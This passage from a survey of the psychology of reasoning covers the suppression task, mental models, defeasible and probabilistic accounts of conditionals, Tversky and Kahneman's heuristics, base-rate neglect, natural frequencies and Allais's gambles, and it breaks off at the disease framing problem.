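Byrne gave everyone a premise about a student: if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. A second group also read that if she has a textbook to read, she will study late there, and a third group read instead that if the library stays open, she will study late there. Participants then received one further fact and had to say what necessarily followed. They could answer that she would, would not, or might or might not study late (or have an essay, when the question ran the other way). Dietz Saldanha and Kakas (2020), in *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task*, give the percentages who drew each conclusion:

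| Fact and conclusion | Essay premise only | With textbook premise | With library premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, so she studies late (modus ponens) | 96% | 96% | 38% |
| Not studying late, so no essay (modus tollens) | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| No essay, so not studying late (denying the antecedent) | 46% | 4% | 63% |
| Studying late, so essay (affirming the consequent) | 71% | 13% | 54% |

Psychologists call the fall from 96 to 38 per cent suppression. The fall is inconsistent with classical logic if the premises keep their meaning. A valid argument has no counterexample, and a new premise can only rule out more cases, so adding one cannot make the argument invalid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The form of the library premise cannot explain the fall, because the textbook premise has the same form and causes no such fall.

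Participants may have stopped taking the premises for granted and instead judged how likely the conclusion was. In *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, Cariani and Rips therefore told students that a conclusion "logically follows" if it must be true when the other statements are. Suppression still occurred. Given "If it was raining, Alicia got wet" and "It was raining", students accepted that Alicia got wet in 92 per cent of their answers. Adding "Alicia might have remembered her umbrella" reduced this to 56 per cent, though only 16 students took part in that experiment.

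Cariani and Rips nevertheless keep monotonic logic. On their account, "if A then B" means that B is true in every situation under consideration in which A is true. Mentioning the umbrella brings in situations that people had been ignoring, so the first premise now covers different situations, and nobody has rejected a valid argument. In an experiment whose premises included "If Alicia remembered her umbrella, Alicia did not get wet", participants accepted on about 90 per cent of trials that either Alicia had remembered her umbrella or she had got wet, so they had not simply discarded the rule about rain. If Cariani and Rips are right, Byrne's results are evidence against the truth-table reading of "if" but not against the classical definition of validity.

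### Mental models

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason by imagining possibilities, which he called mental models, rather than by applying rules of inference. In his theory, people accept a conclusion if they can think of no counterexample, and they make mistakes because they imagine too few possibilities. Over and Evans (2024), in *Human Reasoning*, describe how this works for "if the letter is A, then the number is 4". People begin with a single model, in which the letter is A and the number is 4, and keep in mind only that there may be others. If they learn that the letter is A, they can conclude at once that the number is 4. If they learn that the number is not 4, the first model doesn't help, and they have to work out the possibilities in which the letter is not A. This extra work would explain why, with conditionals like this, nearly everyone accepts the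 first inference (modus ponens) but only about 60 per cent accept the second (modus tollens).

In the selection task, people who have only the model of a D with a 3 choose the D, or the D and the 3. Others also examine every card and add the 7 because it could refute the rule. A few realise that only cards that could refute the rule matter, so they choose the D and the 7. Johnson-Laird and Wason published this account as a flow chart in 1970. Ragni and colleagues turned it into a program with three adjustable probabilities and found that it fitted the four most common choices better than a rival model with four adjustable probabilities.

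They also showed that people choose combinations of cards. In 10,000 simulations of Stahl's experiment, each card was as popular as it had been with the real participants, but the simulated participants chose each card independently of the others. The real choices were more predictable than those in any of the simulations, which counts against theories that treat the task as four separate decisions. However, a significant difference of this kind appeared in only 99 of the 228 experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Khemlani's *50 years of the selection task* (2018). The model's good fit is also weaker support than it looks, because the model has three adjustable numbers and only three of the four percentages can vary freely, since they add up to 100. Ragni and colleagues urge caution about the fit. Johnson-Laird co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis.

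Mental-model theorists say that people in Byrne's experiment use what they know about libraries to merge the two conditionals into "if she has an essay *and* the library stays open, she will study late." When the second conditional is about a textbook, they say, people join the conditions with "or" instead. Cariani and Rips object that the theory doesn't clearly explain when background knowledge will change a model. One version lets a conditional stand for 10 of the 16 possible truth-table patterns, including one in which the only possibility is that neither part is true. Such flexibility makes it easier to describe suppression afterwards than to predict it.

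A second problem concerns the meaning of "if". In 1991 Johnson-Laird and Byrne held that a conditional with all its models spelled out has the classical truth table. On this view, "If A then B" follows from "not A", with strange results. Over and Evans imagine people who are becoming convinced that an investment scheme is a scam. The less likely they are to invest, the more probable the truth table makes "If we invest in the scheme, then our money will be in honest hands". Johnson-Laird and Byrne replied that such inferences are valid but seem improper because the conclusion contains less information than the premise. Over and Evans answer that this may be a reason not to tell someone else the conclusion, but it gives the investors no reason to doubt it privately. Johnson-Laird and colleagues began revising the theory in 2015 and no longer count these inferences as valid.

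### Conclusions that people can withdraw

The cognitive scientist Keith Stenning and the logician Michiel van Lambalgen kept the idea that people reason by logic but chose a different logic. In *Semantic Interpretation as Computation in Nonmonotonic Logic* (2005), they argued that a listener first has to work out what a speaker means, and does so with a defeasible logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In this logic, "if she has an essay, she will study late" means "if she has an essay and nothing abnormal is the case, she will study late".

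Nobody can check every possible abnormality, so people assume that there are none they have not been given reason to consider. This is closed-world reasoning, which Trehan, Laloi and colleagues (2005), in *The Suppression Task Revisited*, illustrate with a railway timetable: if it lists no train at 9.15, travellers conclude that there is none. Let E stand for "she has an essay", L for "she will study late" and O for "the library stays open", and let ab₁ and ab₂ be the abnormalities that could upset each conditional. The first group in Byrne's experiment has

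1. If E and not ab₁, then L.
2. E.

Nothing suggests an abnormality, so ab₁ is false and L follows. The group with the library premise has more to work with:

1. If E and not ab₁, then L.
2. If O and not ab₂, then L.
3. If not O, then ab₁ (a closed library would upset the essay rule).
4. If not E, then ab₂ (she needs a reason to go to the library).
5. E.

The closed-world step assumes that the abnormalities in lines 3 and 4 are the only ones. It turns each "if" in those lines into "if and only if", so that ab₁ is true exactly when the library is closed. "Not ab₁" is then equivalent to O, and "not ab₂" to E. Substituting these in lines 1 and 2 gives the same result both times:

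If E and O, then L.

Participants know E but not O. Stenning and van Lambalgen use the truth values true, false and undecided. O stays undecided here, so L does too. The closed-world assumption applies to the abnormalities but not to whether the library is open. If it applied to both, participants would conclude that the library was closed.

A textbook to read (T) is not an obstacle to writing an essay, so with the textbook premise both abnormalities are false and the result is "L if and only if E or T". L still follows from E, but "not L" no longer follows from "not E", because she may have a textbook to read. With the essay premise alone, the result is "L if and only if E", so "not L" does follow from "not E". The same logic explains why people commit this fallacy and why the rate falls from 46 to 4 per cent in the textbook group. Inferences from L back to E require one more closed-world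 assumption, that the conditionals mentioned are the only ways in which L can come about.

*Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) reports that Emmanuelle Dietz and colleagues pointed out a technical flaw in the original system in 2012 and repaired it by using a different three-valued logic, that of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a conditional between two undecided statements is true. A more serious difficulty is that the derivation gives everyone in a group the same answer, while 38 per cent of Byrne's third group still concluded that she would study late. Stenning and van Lambalgen would say that these people interpreted the premises differently, and some of their own participants did restate the two conditionals as a single one with "and" or "or". Dietz Saldanha and Kakas instead let arguments for and against a conclusion compete, so that someone who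 thinks of a closed library has two acceptable arguments and no definite conclusion.

Cariani and Rips ask why a reasoner who considers an umbrella should ignore raincoats, awnings and trees. They answer that a helpful speaker would have mentioned these other things, so their explanation relies on an account of conversation. Stenning and van Lambalgen could accept this, since their logic is meant to describe interpretation, but they would still need to explain which abnormalities come to mind.

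Their account of the selection task also relies on interpretation. They questioned participants during the task and concluded that people understood the rule in several ways. Some thought it allowed exceptions, so a single D with a 7 need not refute it. Others chose only the D because they thought that if it refuted the rule, turning any other card would be pointless. These difficulties don't arise with the drinking rule, because participants judge each drinker separately and the rule is not in question. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* objects that the theory gives no procedure for choosing cards from an interpretation. It adds that a person's choices of cards depend on one another even for rules like the drinking rule.

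### Degrees of belief in "if"

The third replacement starts from uncertainty. On this approach, people believe "if A then B" to the degree that they think B probable given A:

P(if A then B) = P(B given A).

Psychologists tested this by asking people about packs of cards. A pack might contain 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. Participants were asked how likely it is that if a card drawn at random is yellow, it has a circle on it. The conditional probability is 1/5, or 20 per cent. On the truth-table reading, the conditional is true of every card except the yellow diamonds, so its probability is 33/37, or 89 per cent. Someone who answers with the probability of "yellow and circle" will say 1/37, or about 3 per cent.

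Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over, and separately Klaus Oberauer and Oliver Wilhelm, published experiments of this type in 2003. The conditional probability was the most common answer, and very few participants gave the truth-table answer. In 2007 Over and colleagues extended the test to everyday claims, such as that congestion would improve if petrol became more expensive. Participants gave a probability for each of the four rows of the truth table and another for the conditional. The conditional probability calculated from the rows was the best predictor of the probability they gave for the conditional.

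A substantial minority of participants in the card experiments gave the probability of "A and B". Defenders of the approach think these people considered the yellow circles but stopped before comparing them with the other yellow cards. Conditionals with unrelated parts are harder for defenders to explain. Rudnicki and Łukowski give the example "If Poland is an apple then apples are a fruit", which is true on the truth table but nobody accepts. Conditional probability does not obviously help, because B can be very probable given A even when A has no bearing on B. Over and Evans claim only that the equation holds for many conditionals.

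The approach has its own definition of validity, from the philosopher Ernest Adams. The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability, and an argument is valid if the uncertainty of its conclusion can never exceed the total uncertainty of its premises. Someone may be 90 per cent confident that she will study late if she has an essay, and 95 per cent confident that she has one. Her uncertainties are then 0.10 and 0.05, so she must be at least 85 per cent confident that she will study late. Modus ponens is valid by this test, and it stays valid however many premises are added.

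Suppression then requires no special logic. Mentioning the library makes people less confident that an essay will lead to late study, and so less confident of the conclusion, but Over and Evans suggest that they have not abandoned the inference.

But usually more than 90 per cent of participants accept modus ponens when nobody mentions that libraries close or that people own umbrellas, although they know both. Cariani and Rips make the same point with the sentence "If car X10 runs into a brick wall, it will speed up". People surely find it less probable than the same sentence with "stop" instead of "speed up", but under strict instructions they accept modus ponens equally often with both. The probabilistic approach also has no rule for how much mentioning a possibility should change a probability. Its defenders reply that the mention affects which possibilities people consider relevant, and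 that many participants cannot fully set aside what they believe. The first reply again depends on an account of conversation.

### Choosing cards for information

In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that choosing the D and the 3 is sensible. They proposed that people take Wason's rule as a claim about cards in general and want to know whether the number depends on the letter. If it does, a D comes with a 3, perhaps with rare exceptions. If it does not, 3s are as common behind Ds as behind other letters. The best card to turn is the one expected to reduce uncertainty between these two hypotheses the most.

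Oaksford and Chater measured uncertainty with Claude Shannon's formula from information theory, adding up −P × log₂P over the hypotheses. Two equally probable hypotheses have an uncertainty of 1 bit, and certainty has 0. Suppose the hypotheses are equally probable, one card in ten has a D, one in five has a 3, and the dependence hypothesis allows no exceptions. If there is dependence, the D is certain to have a 3 on its back, and otherwise the chance is 0.2, so the overall chance of finding a 3 is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, finding one raises the probability of dependence to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and leaves an uncertainty of 0.65 bits. Finding any other number settles the question. The expected gain is therefore

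1 − (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.61 bits.

The same calculation gives 0.15 bits for the 3, 0.05 for the 7 and 0.01 for the K. People tend to prefer the cards in this order, and Oaksford and Chater found the same order in their meta-analysis of 34 experiments with abstract rules.

The order depends on Ds and 3s being rare. If four cards in five had a D and nine in ten had a 3, the 7 would be worth 0.61 bits and the 3 only 0.01. Oaksford and Chater consider rarity a reasonable default because most everyday conditionals are about small classes of things. Rarity also explains why nobody tests "all ravens are black" by inspecting white objects, although the rule is logically equivalent to "anything that is not black is not a raven". White objects are so common, and ravens so rare, that inspecting a white object provides almost no information. Experiments that change how common the items are give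 this account some support. In 1994, when Kris Kirby made the items in the "if" part more common, more people chose the card that corresponds to the 7.

The rule in the instructions, however, is about the four cards on the table, so information about cards in general does not help to test it. Masasi Hattori turned the theory into numerical predictions in 2002, and in Hattori's experiments most participants were not sensitive to the probabilities. Hattori's version also assumed that people choose each card independently, which the later meta-analysis contradicted. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* reports Oaksford's reply that independence was assumed for convenience in measuring fit and is not central to the theory. The 1994 version did predict which pairs of cards people would tend to choose together, but only after Oaksford and Chater had added the same constant to the value of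 every card. They needed the constant to fit the data, and it has no rational basis.

### Belief, instructions and the choice of a logic

Over and Evans favour the probabilistic approach, partly because beliefs influence reasoning even when people try to ignore them. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, 71 per cent of participants accepted an invalid argument whose conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10 per cent accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich people. Logic still influenced participants, who accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. Under the probabilistic approach, people can reasonably doubt a conclusion because they doubt a premise, but accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable is still an error.

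Instructions and ability also affect how people reason. In 2010 Evans and colleagues asked one group how strongly they believed the conclusions of conditional arguments, and participants of all abilities were less confident when the conditional was hard to believe. They told another group to assume the premises and decide what necessarily followed, and in that group beliefs affected only participants with lower scores on an intelligence test. People with higher scores can evidently reason from premises they reject, as classical logic requires, but they do so only when asked.

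Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning (2014), in *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing*, conclude from such variation that probability should not replace classical logic as the one standard for all reasoning. Someone following a story should be ready to withdraw conclusions as it unfolds, while someone trying to win a dispute needs conclusions that no opponent can refute. They predicted that people would reason more classically in a dispute, and tested this with syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises about "all", "some" or "no". Participants did reason more classically in the dispute than in the usual task of drawing a conclusion.

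## Judging probability by resemblance and recall, 1971 to the present

In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed that people seldom work out a probability, even roughly. Instead they answer an easier question, such as how well a person fits a type or how readily examples come to mind, and give that answer as the probability. This contradicted Peterson and Beach's 1967 conclusion that probability theory is a good first approximation to human inference. The main evidence was that people often neglect base rates, meaning how common something is in general. Later experiments showed that this neglect is not universal and depends on the format of the problem.

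### Resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, compared judging probability with judging distance. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks. This usually works, but in haze it makes objects seem farther away than they are. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by similar shortcuts, which they called heuristics. They thought these heuristics were generally useful but sometimes led to severe errors.

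People who use the representativeness heuristic judge a probability by how closely a case resembles a type. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested this with a description of Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student who liked order, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. A third group, of 69 people, estimated the share of all graduate students in each field, and the correlation between these estimates and the likelihood ranking was −0.65.

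More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the third group estimated that 7 per cent of students were in computer science and 20 per cent in humanities and education. Bayes' rule allows this if the description is about three times as likely to fit a student in computer science as one in humanities or education. But the psychology students had learned that a psychologist wrote the description from personality tests while Tom was at school. They expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23 per cent of the time, little better than the 20 per cent or so they would get by naming the largest field for every student.

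Representativeness also predicts that people will overlook the size of a sample, because a small sample can resemble a population as closely as a large one. In 1971 Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists trusted small samples far too much. They later told students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said the two would be about the same, and 21 chose each hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital will have about 55 such days and the larger about 25.

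### Ease of recall

Availability is the heuristic of judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an experiment in *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. A separate group tried to write down the names and remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

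These results could reflect either how easily people remembered the names or how many they remembered. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, presumably because the last few were hard to recall.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is less convincing. They asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V is more common as the first or the third letter of a word, and 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. All five are more common as the third letter, and Tversky and Kahneman argued that people made the mistake because it is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. But in the word count they used, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter, and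 they chose their five from those eight. Someone who had correctly learned that most consonants are more common as the first letter would have made the same mistakes.

### Lawyers, engineers and cabs

Kahneman and Tversky gave 85 people five short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked for the probability that each person was an engineer. Another 86 people read the same descriptions but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a description belongs to an engineer are the base-rate odds multiplied by how much better it fits engineers than lawyers. The fit is the same for both groups, so their odds should differ by a factor of

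(70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.44.

If the first group judged a description 50 per cent likely to be an engineer's, for example, the second should have said 84 per cent. The average estimates were 50 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second. This difference was too large to be chance, but much smaller than Bayes' rule requires. One description, of a married man called Dick who was able and well liked, had nothing to do with either profession. Both groups judged him 50 per cent likely to be an engineer. Without any description, the first group correctly answered 30 per cent and the second 70 per cent.

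In the cab problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that this witness identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time in similar light. The probability that the cab was blue is

(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

The cab is more likely to be green than blue, because there are so many green cabs for the witness to mistake for blue ones. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report that people usually put the probability that the cab is blue at 0.80, the accuracy of the witness. When the problem leaves out the witness, almost everyone answers 0.15.

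Doctors can make the same mistake. Samuels and colleagues describe a case in which staff and students at Harvard Medical School were asked how likely it is that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test is wrongly positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If the test detects every case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a person who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. Only 18 per cent of those asked gave an answer close to this, and 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

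### When people use base rates

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) tested mostly applicants to the Hebrew University, who answered the problems during their entrance exams and so had good reason to try hard. On the cab problem, 36 per cent of people gave the answer 80 per cent, and only about 10 per cent came near 41 per cent. Bar-Hillel suggested that people rank information by how relevant it seems, let the most relevant item override the rest, and combine two items only if both seem equally relevant. A witness who saw this particular cab seems more relevant than the mix of cabs in the city.

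In one version, two witnesses, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, both said that the cab belonged to the smaller company. Of 29 people, 24 answered 75 per cent, the average of the two accuracy rates. If the witnesses' errors are independent, the correct answer is 62 per cent, while ignoring the base rate gives 90 per cent. The usual answer fell from 80 per cent with one witness to 75 per cent with two, even though the second agreed with the first. So these people were not simply applying Bayes' rule without the base rate.

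Other versions made the base rate seem more relevant or the evidence less so. In one, an injured pedestrian had not seen the cab but had heard an intercom. Intercoms were installed in 80 per cent of the smaller company's cabs and 20 per cent of the larger company's, and the median answer was 48 per cent. In another, Tversky and Kahneman made the two companies equal in size but told people that green cabs caused 85 per cent of cab accidents. This suggests that the green cabs have worse drivers, and the median answer fell from 80 to 60 per cent.

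Changes of this kind don't always work. Bar-Hillel wrote five stories in which the base rate described the individual suspects, such as two motors with different breakdown records. The median answers ranged from 38 to 75 per cent, and in three of the stories 80 per cent was still the most common answer. Even a median close to 41 per cent is weak evidence of good reasoning, because the answers to these problems varied widely.

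The results for worthless descriptions like Dick's varied too. Tversky and Kahneman noted that in one later experiment people relied entirely on the base rate, while in most the description only weakened the base rate's effect. One possible cause is that people do not believe the descriptions were drawn at random. In 1988, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and base rates had more influence.

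### Cohen's argument that experiments cannot show irrationality

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment of this sort could show people to be irrational. His argument relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which Samuels and colleagues trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker says, including slips. Linguists work out a language's grammar from its speakers' judgements of which sentences are acceptable, so it makes no sense to say that all its speakers have the grammar wrong.

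Cohen thought the same was true of reasoning. He argued that we can decide which rules of reasoning are correct only by organising people's considered intuitions into a consistent system. Psychologists must use the same intuitions to describe people's competence, so the description and the standard will always agree. An experiment can still reveal lapses of performance, a lack of mathematical training, or the experimenter's use of the wrong rule.

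Cohen believed that the cab problem applied the wrong rule, because the number of cabs in a city is not evidence about a particular accident. In his medical parallel, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates B. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 19/23, or 83 per cent, but Cohen thought the patient should choose the treatment for B.

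Of 2,000 such patients, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test will indicate B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 follow Cohen's advice, 380 will get the wrong treatment. Cohen's objection is stronger against the cab problem, where nobody has said that blue and green cabs are equally likely to be out at night or to hit someone.

The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already pointed out a weakness in Cohen's general argument in 1980. Some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of red at roulette, even after thinking about it. If considered intuitions set the standard, the fallacy is a correct rule for these people. Cohen could answer that they would give it up after more reflection or teaching, but then the standard no longer comes from the intuitions they have. Cohen was right that an error exists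 only relative to a rule that someone has to justify. But a doctor who mistakes a probability of 2 per cent for one of 95 per cent does the same harm whether the fault lies in competence or performance.

### Counting people instead of combining percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that the difficulty lies largely in the way experimenters present the numbers. Their best-known example concerns breast cancer screening. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of women without it. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

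(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078.

The same facts can be stated as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer:

8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage called such counts natural frequencies, because they are the totals a person would reach by meeting the women one at a time. They used 15 problems, including the cab problem, and counted an answer as correct only if it was exact and the person's notes showed how they had reached it. Hertwig and Ortmann report in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy* that people solved about one problem in six with probabilities and about one in two with natural frequencies. The format also helped physicians in a later experiment (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999), in which 8 per cent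 came close to the right answer on the mammography problem with probabilities and 46 per cent with frequencies.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported even larger gains in 1996 with versions of the Harvard problem. According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, 12 to 36 per cent of answers were correct when the question was about a single person's chance, and 76 to 92 per cent were correct when both the information and the answer were frequencies.

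McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of these experiments. Their meta-analysis, published in 2017, found that on average 4 per cent of answers were correct with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore help, but about three quarters of people still fail. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities and then got stuck. Numeracy matters too, since among 342 college students natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high in it.

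Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, like Cosmides and Tooby, think minds evolved to handle counts because people met events one by one long before anyone invented percentages. Others think counts make it easy to see that the 8 women are part of the 103. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, point out that the first account implies an automatic process and the second a deliberate one. They found that people's thinking styles predicted whether they solved the problems, which fits the second account better.

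The arithmetic is also shorter, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is. A person can divide 8 by 103 without thinking about the base rate. Counts that leave out the base rate, such as "80 of every 100 women with cancer", do not have this advantage. People who succeed with natural frequencies have understood which group the question is about, but they may still be unable to combine a base rate with other evidence.

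### Vague heuristics and exact rules

Gigerenzer also objected that Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics are too vague to predict what people will do. Representativeness is supposed to lead gamblers to expect black after a run of red, because a mixture of colors looks more random. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky used the same heuristic to explain why basketball fans expect a player who has just scored several times to score again. A theory that can explain both expectations needs to specify in advance when each will occur.

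Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that psychologists can measure representativeness without defining it in advance. In the Tom W. experiment, one group's ratings of similarity predicted another group's ratings of probability. Tversky and Kahneman had also sometimes predicted which heuristic people would use. For example, they expected people to use availability on one problem and representativeness on another with the same mathematics. In the first, they showed 73 people a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that run from top to bottom through one symbol in each row. Paths with five Xs and one O are more common than paths with six Xs (40 per cent against 33), but all-X paths are easier to trace, and 54 people thought they were more common. In the second, given to another 82 people, six players each receive a card from a deck that is five-sixths X. Five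 Xs and one O resembles the deck, and 71 people correctly chose it as the more common deal. But Tversky and Kahneman had only a loose principle for predicting which heuristic people would use on a new problem.

Gigerenzer's alternative was a set of "fast and frugal" heuristics, which specify what information to look for, when to stop looking and how to decide. The best known is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person goes through clues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one that favours one city and chooses that city. If the first clue is whether a city is the national capital, someone comparing Canberra with Perth chooses Canberra without considering any other clue.

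That answer is wrong, but the clue is a good one. Hertwig and Ortmann calculate that it gives the right answer in 74 per cent of comparisons between Canberra and the rest of Australia's 20 largest cities. Someone who knows this and is about 75 per cent confident is well calibrated, but will appear overconfident if an experimenter asks only about the five cities larger than Canberra. Gigerenzer and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that overconfidence would disappear if the questions were a random sample. In 1991 they tested people on randomly chosen pairs of German cities and found that 71.7 per cent of answers were correct and average confidence was 70.8 per cent. With general-knowledge questions selected in the usual way, 52.9 per cent of answers were correct and average confidence was 66.7 per cent.

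Ignoring information can even improve accuracy. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets. It was right on about 71 per cent of new cases, compared with 68 per cent for multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression did better on the cases it had been fitted to, because it had also fitted chance patterns in them.

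Take-the-best is an exact rule, which makes it easier to refute, and experiments have counted against it as a general description of behaviour. When Ben Newell and David Shanks made people pay for each clue in 2003, many kept buying clues after finding one that settled the choice. Take-the-best also picks the larger of two things and does not produce a probability, so it cannot be used to solve the cab problem.

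## Choices between gambles, framing effects and prospect theory, 1953 to the present

Someone who judges probabilities accurately can still make choices that break the rules of expected utility. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles that most people rank in a way that breaks these rules, whatever values they place on the prizes. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people often reverse a choice when they read about the same options in different words. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, explains much of both findings with one curve for values and another for probabilities. Large replications support both findings, but researchers still disagree about why wording affects choices and whether it is a mistake to let it do so.

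### Allais's two pairs of gambles

Imagine a draw of one ticket from 100. The table lists what each of Allais's four gambles pays, in millions of francs.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People first choose between A, which pays 100 million for certain, and B, which offers a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between C, which offers an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and D, which offers a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Most people choose A and D.

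Let u(100) and u(500) be the utilities of the two prizes, and let winning nothing have a utility of 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100).

These inequalities contradict each other. Anyone who prefers A must value 500 million at less than 1.1 times the value they give 100 million, and anyone who prefers D must value it at more than that. A dislike of risk can explain choosing A, but no utilities can explain choosing both A and D.

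The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so under the principle only tickets 1 to 11 should affect either choice. On those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

Savage himself chose A and D when he first saw the gambles. He then set them out in a table like this one, decided that he had made a mistake, and switched from D to C. Allais concluded instead that a reasonable person may value certainty for its own sake and that the theory is wrong. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for both positions, and many still broke Savage's principle.

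People choose this way even when nobody states the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 156 money managers bets on how much the Dow Jones index would rise by the next day's close. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Of the managers, 68 per cent chose the certain $25,000. A second problem changed only the payment for a rise of less than 30 points, which became nothing in both options. This time 77 per cent chose the option that could pay $75,000, and 53 per cent made both of these choices.

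The money managers' choices also count against regret as an explanation of how people choose in Allais's gambles. In regret theory, people dread learning that the other option would have paid more. The theory can explain the choice of A and D if people imagine a separate draw for each gamble. But the same movement of the index settled both of the money managers' bets, and in that case regret theory, too, predicts consistent choices.

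Certainty seems to have a special appeal. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave groups of students different versions of one choice, and one student in ten played for real money. In one group, 78 per cent preferred a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45. In another, 58 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, which cannot change which option has the higher expected utility.

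The third group considered a game with two stages. The game had a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with no prize. Otherwise the player would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, whichever they had chosen before the game began. The overall chances of winning were therefore 25 and 20 per cent, as for the second group, but 74 per cent chose the $30. They apparently ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain. Unlike Allais's gambles, the two-stage game and the second group's choice are the same problem in different words.

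### The disease problem

In another of their 1981 problems, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, expected to kill 600 people, and to choose one of two programmes to combat it. They described the programmes' outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths.

| Group | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
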